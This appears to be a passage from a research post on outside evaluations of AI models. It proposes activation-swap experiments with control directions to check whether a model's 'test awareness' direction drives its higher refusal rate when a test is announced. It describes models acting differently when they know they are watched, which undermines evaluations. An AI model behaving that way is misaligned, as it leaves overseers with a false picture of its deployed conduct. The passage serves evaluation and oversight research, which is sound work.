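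The evaluator may also be able to answer a practical question without relying on the direction. In the constructed case, announcing a test raised the log-odds of refusal by 1.0, enough to raise a refusal rate from 50% to 73%, so announced tests can overstate how often the model refuses such requests in ordinary use. This finding comes from comparing replies, so it holds whether the effect passed through the direction or a bypass path.

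Whether the model uses the direction matters when someone wants to explain the model's behaviour or change it through the direction. A report that the model refused because it recognised a test is a claim about use. If it is about one particular refusal, it is also a counterfactual claim, which even an intervention's average effect would not establish. A developer who plans to remove the direction so that the model behaves in tests as it would in deployment also needs to know whether refusals depend on it. If they don't, the probe may stop detecting test awareness while the model still refuses more often in tests than in deployment.

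### The smallest intervention to request

An evaluator who needs to establish that a model uses a concept direction can ask the developer to run one small experiment. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). This access lets an outside evaluator run processes on a model without copying its parameters. The tests they list for outside evaluators include steering and concept erasure, which removes a feature from the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues note that an interface can support such work while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

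For the constructed case, the evaluator could send 100 borderline requests, each in a plain version and a version that announces a test. The developer would swap the two versions' projections at the last token of layer 30, much as Emneby's group swapped birth years, and leave the rest of each activation alone:

h′ = h + (s* − h · v)v

Here v has length 1, and s* is the projection from the other version of the same request, so the inserted value is one that occurs on a real prompt. If the announcement's whole effect passes through this signal, inserting the announced version's projection into the plain version should raise the log-odds of refusal by about 1.0, and the reverse swap should lower them by about the same amount. If the effect runs entirely through a bypass path, neither swap should change the log-odds.

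The developer would also make changes of the same size along 20 control directions, the smallest number that allows a p-value below 0.05. Running each of 200 prompts once without an edit, once with the swap and once with each control takes 4,400 runs. Each run can stop at the first word of the reply. By comparison, Heidari and colleagues ran 3,374 steering experiments with 1,000 prompts each, which produced about 3.4 million replies.

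The developer needs to return only the log-probabilities, so no weights or new activations leave its servers. But the evaluator has to trust that the developer made the edits correctly. Labelling the 21 directions with random numbers would make it harder for the developer to favour a particular result. The evaluator could also include an edit of size zero, which should reproduce the log-probabilities already on record. It could also include a direction known to change refusals, which should change them again.

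A yes-or-no answer from the developer would be much less useful than these numbers, because it wouldn't let the evaluator compare the direction with the controls. Companies sometimes give such answers. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results.

If the swaps change refusals more than the controls do, the evaluator can claim that the model uses the signal along this direction in these prompts. The direction might still overlap with a direction for official tone. To check, the evaluator can fit a tone direction t of length 1 and ask for a second edit along v − (v · t)t, the part of v perpendicular to t.

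If the swaps have no effect, the evaluator should request swaps at every token of the prompt and at several layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction. Later layers can read the signal from earlier tokens, which the original swaps leave unchanged, and an edit at a single layer can miss an effect.

Evaluators should prepare these requests before their access begins. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.
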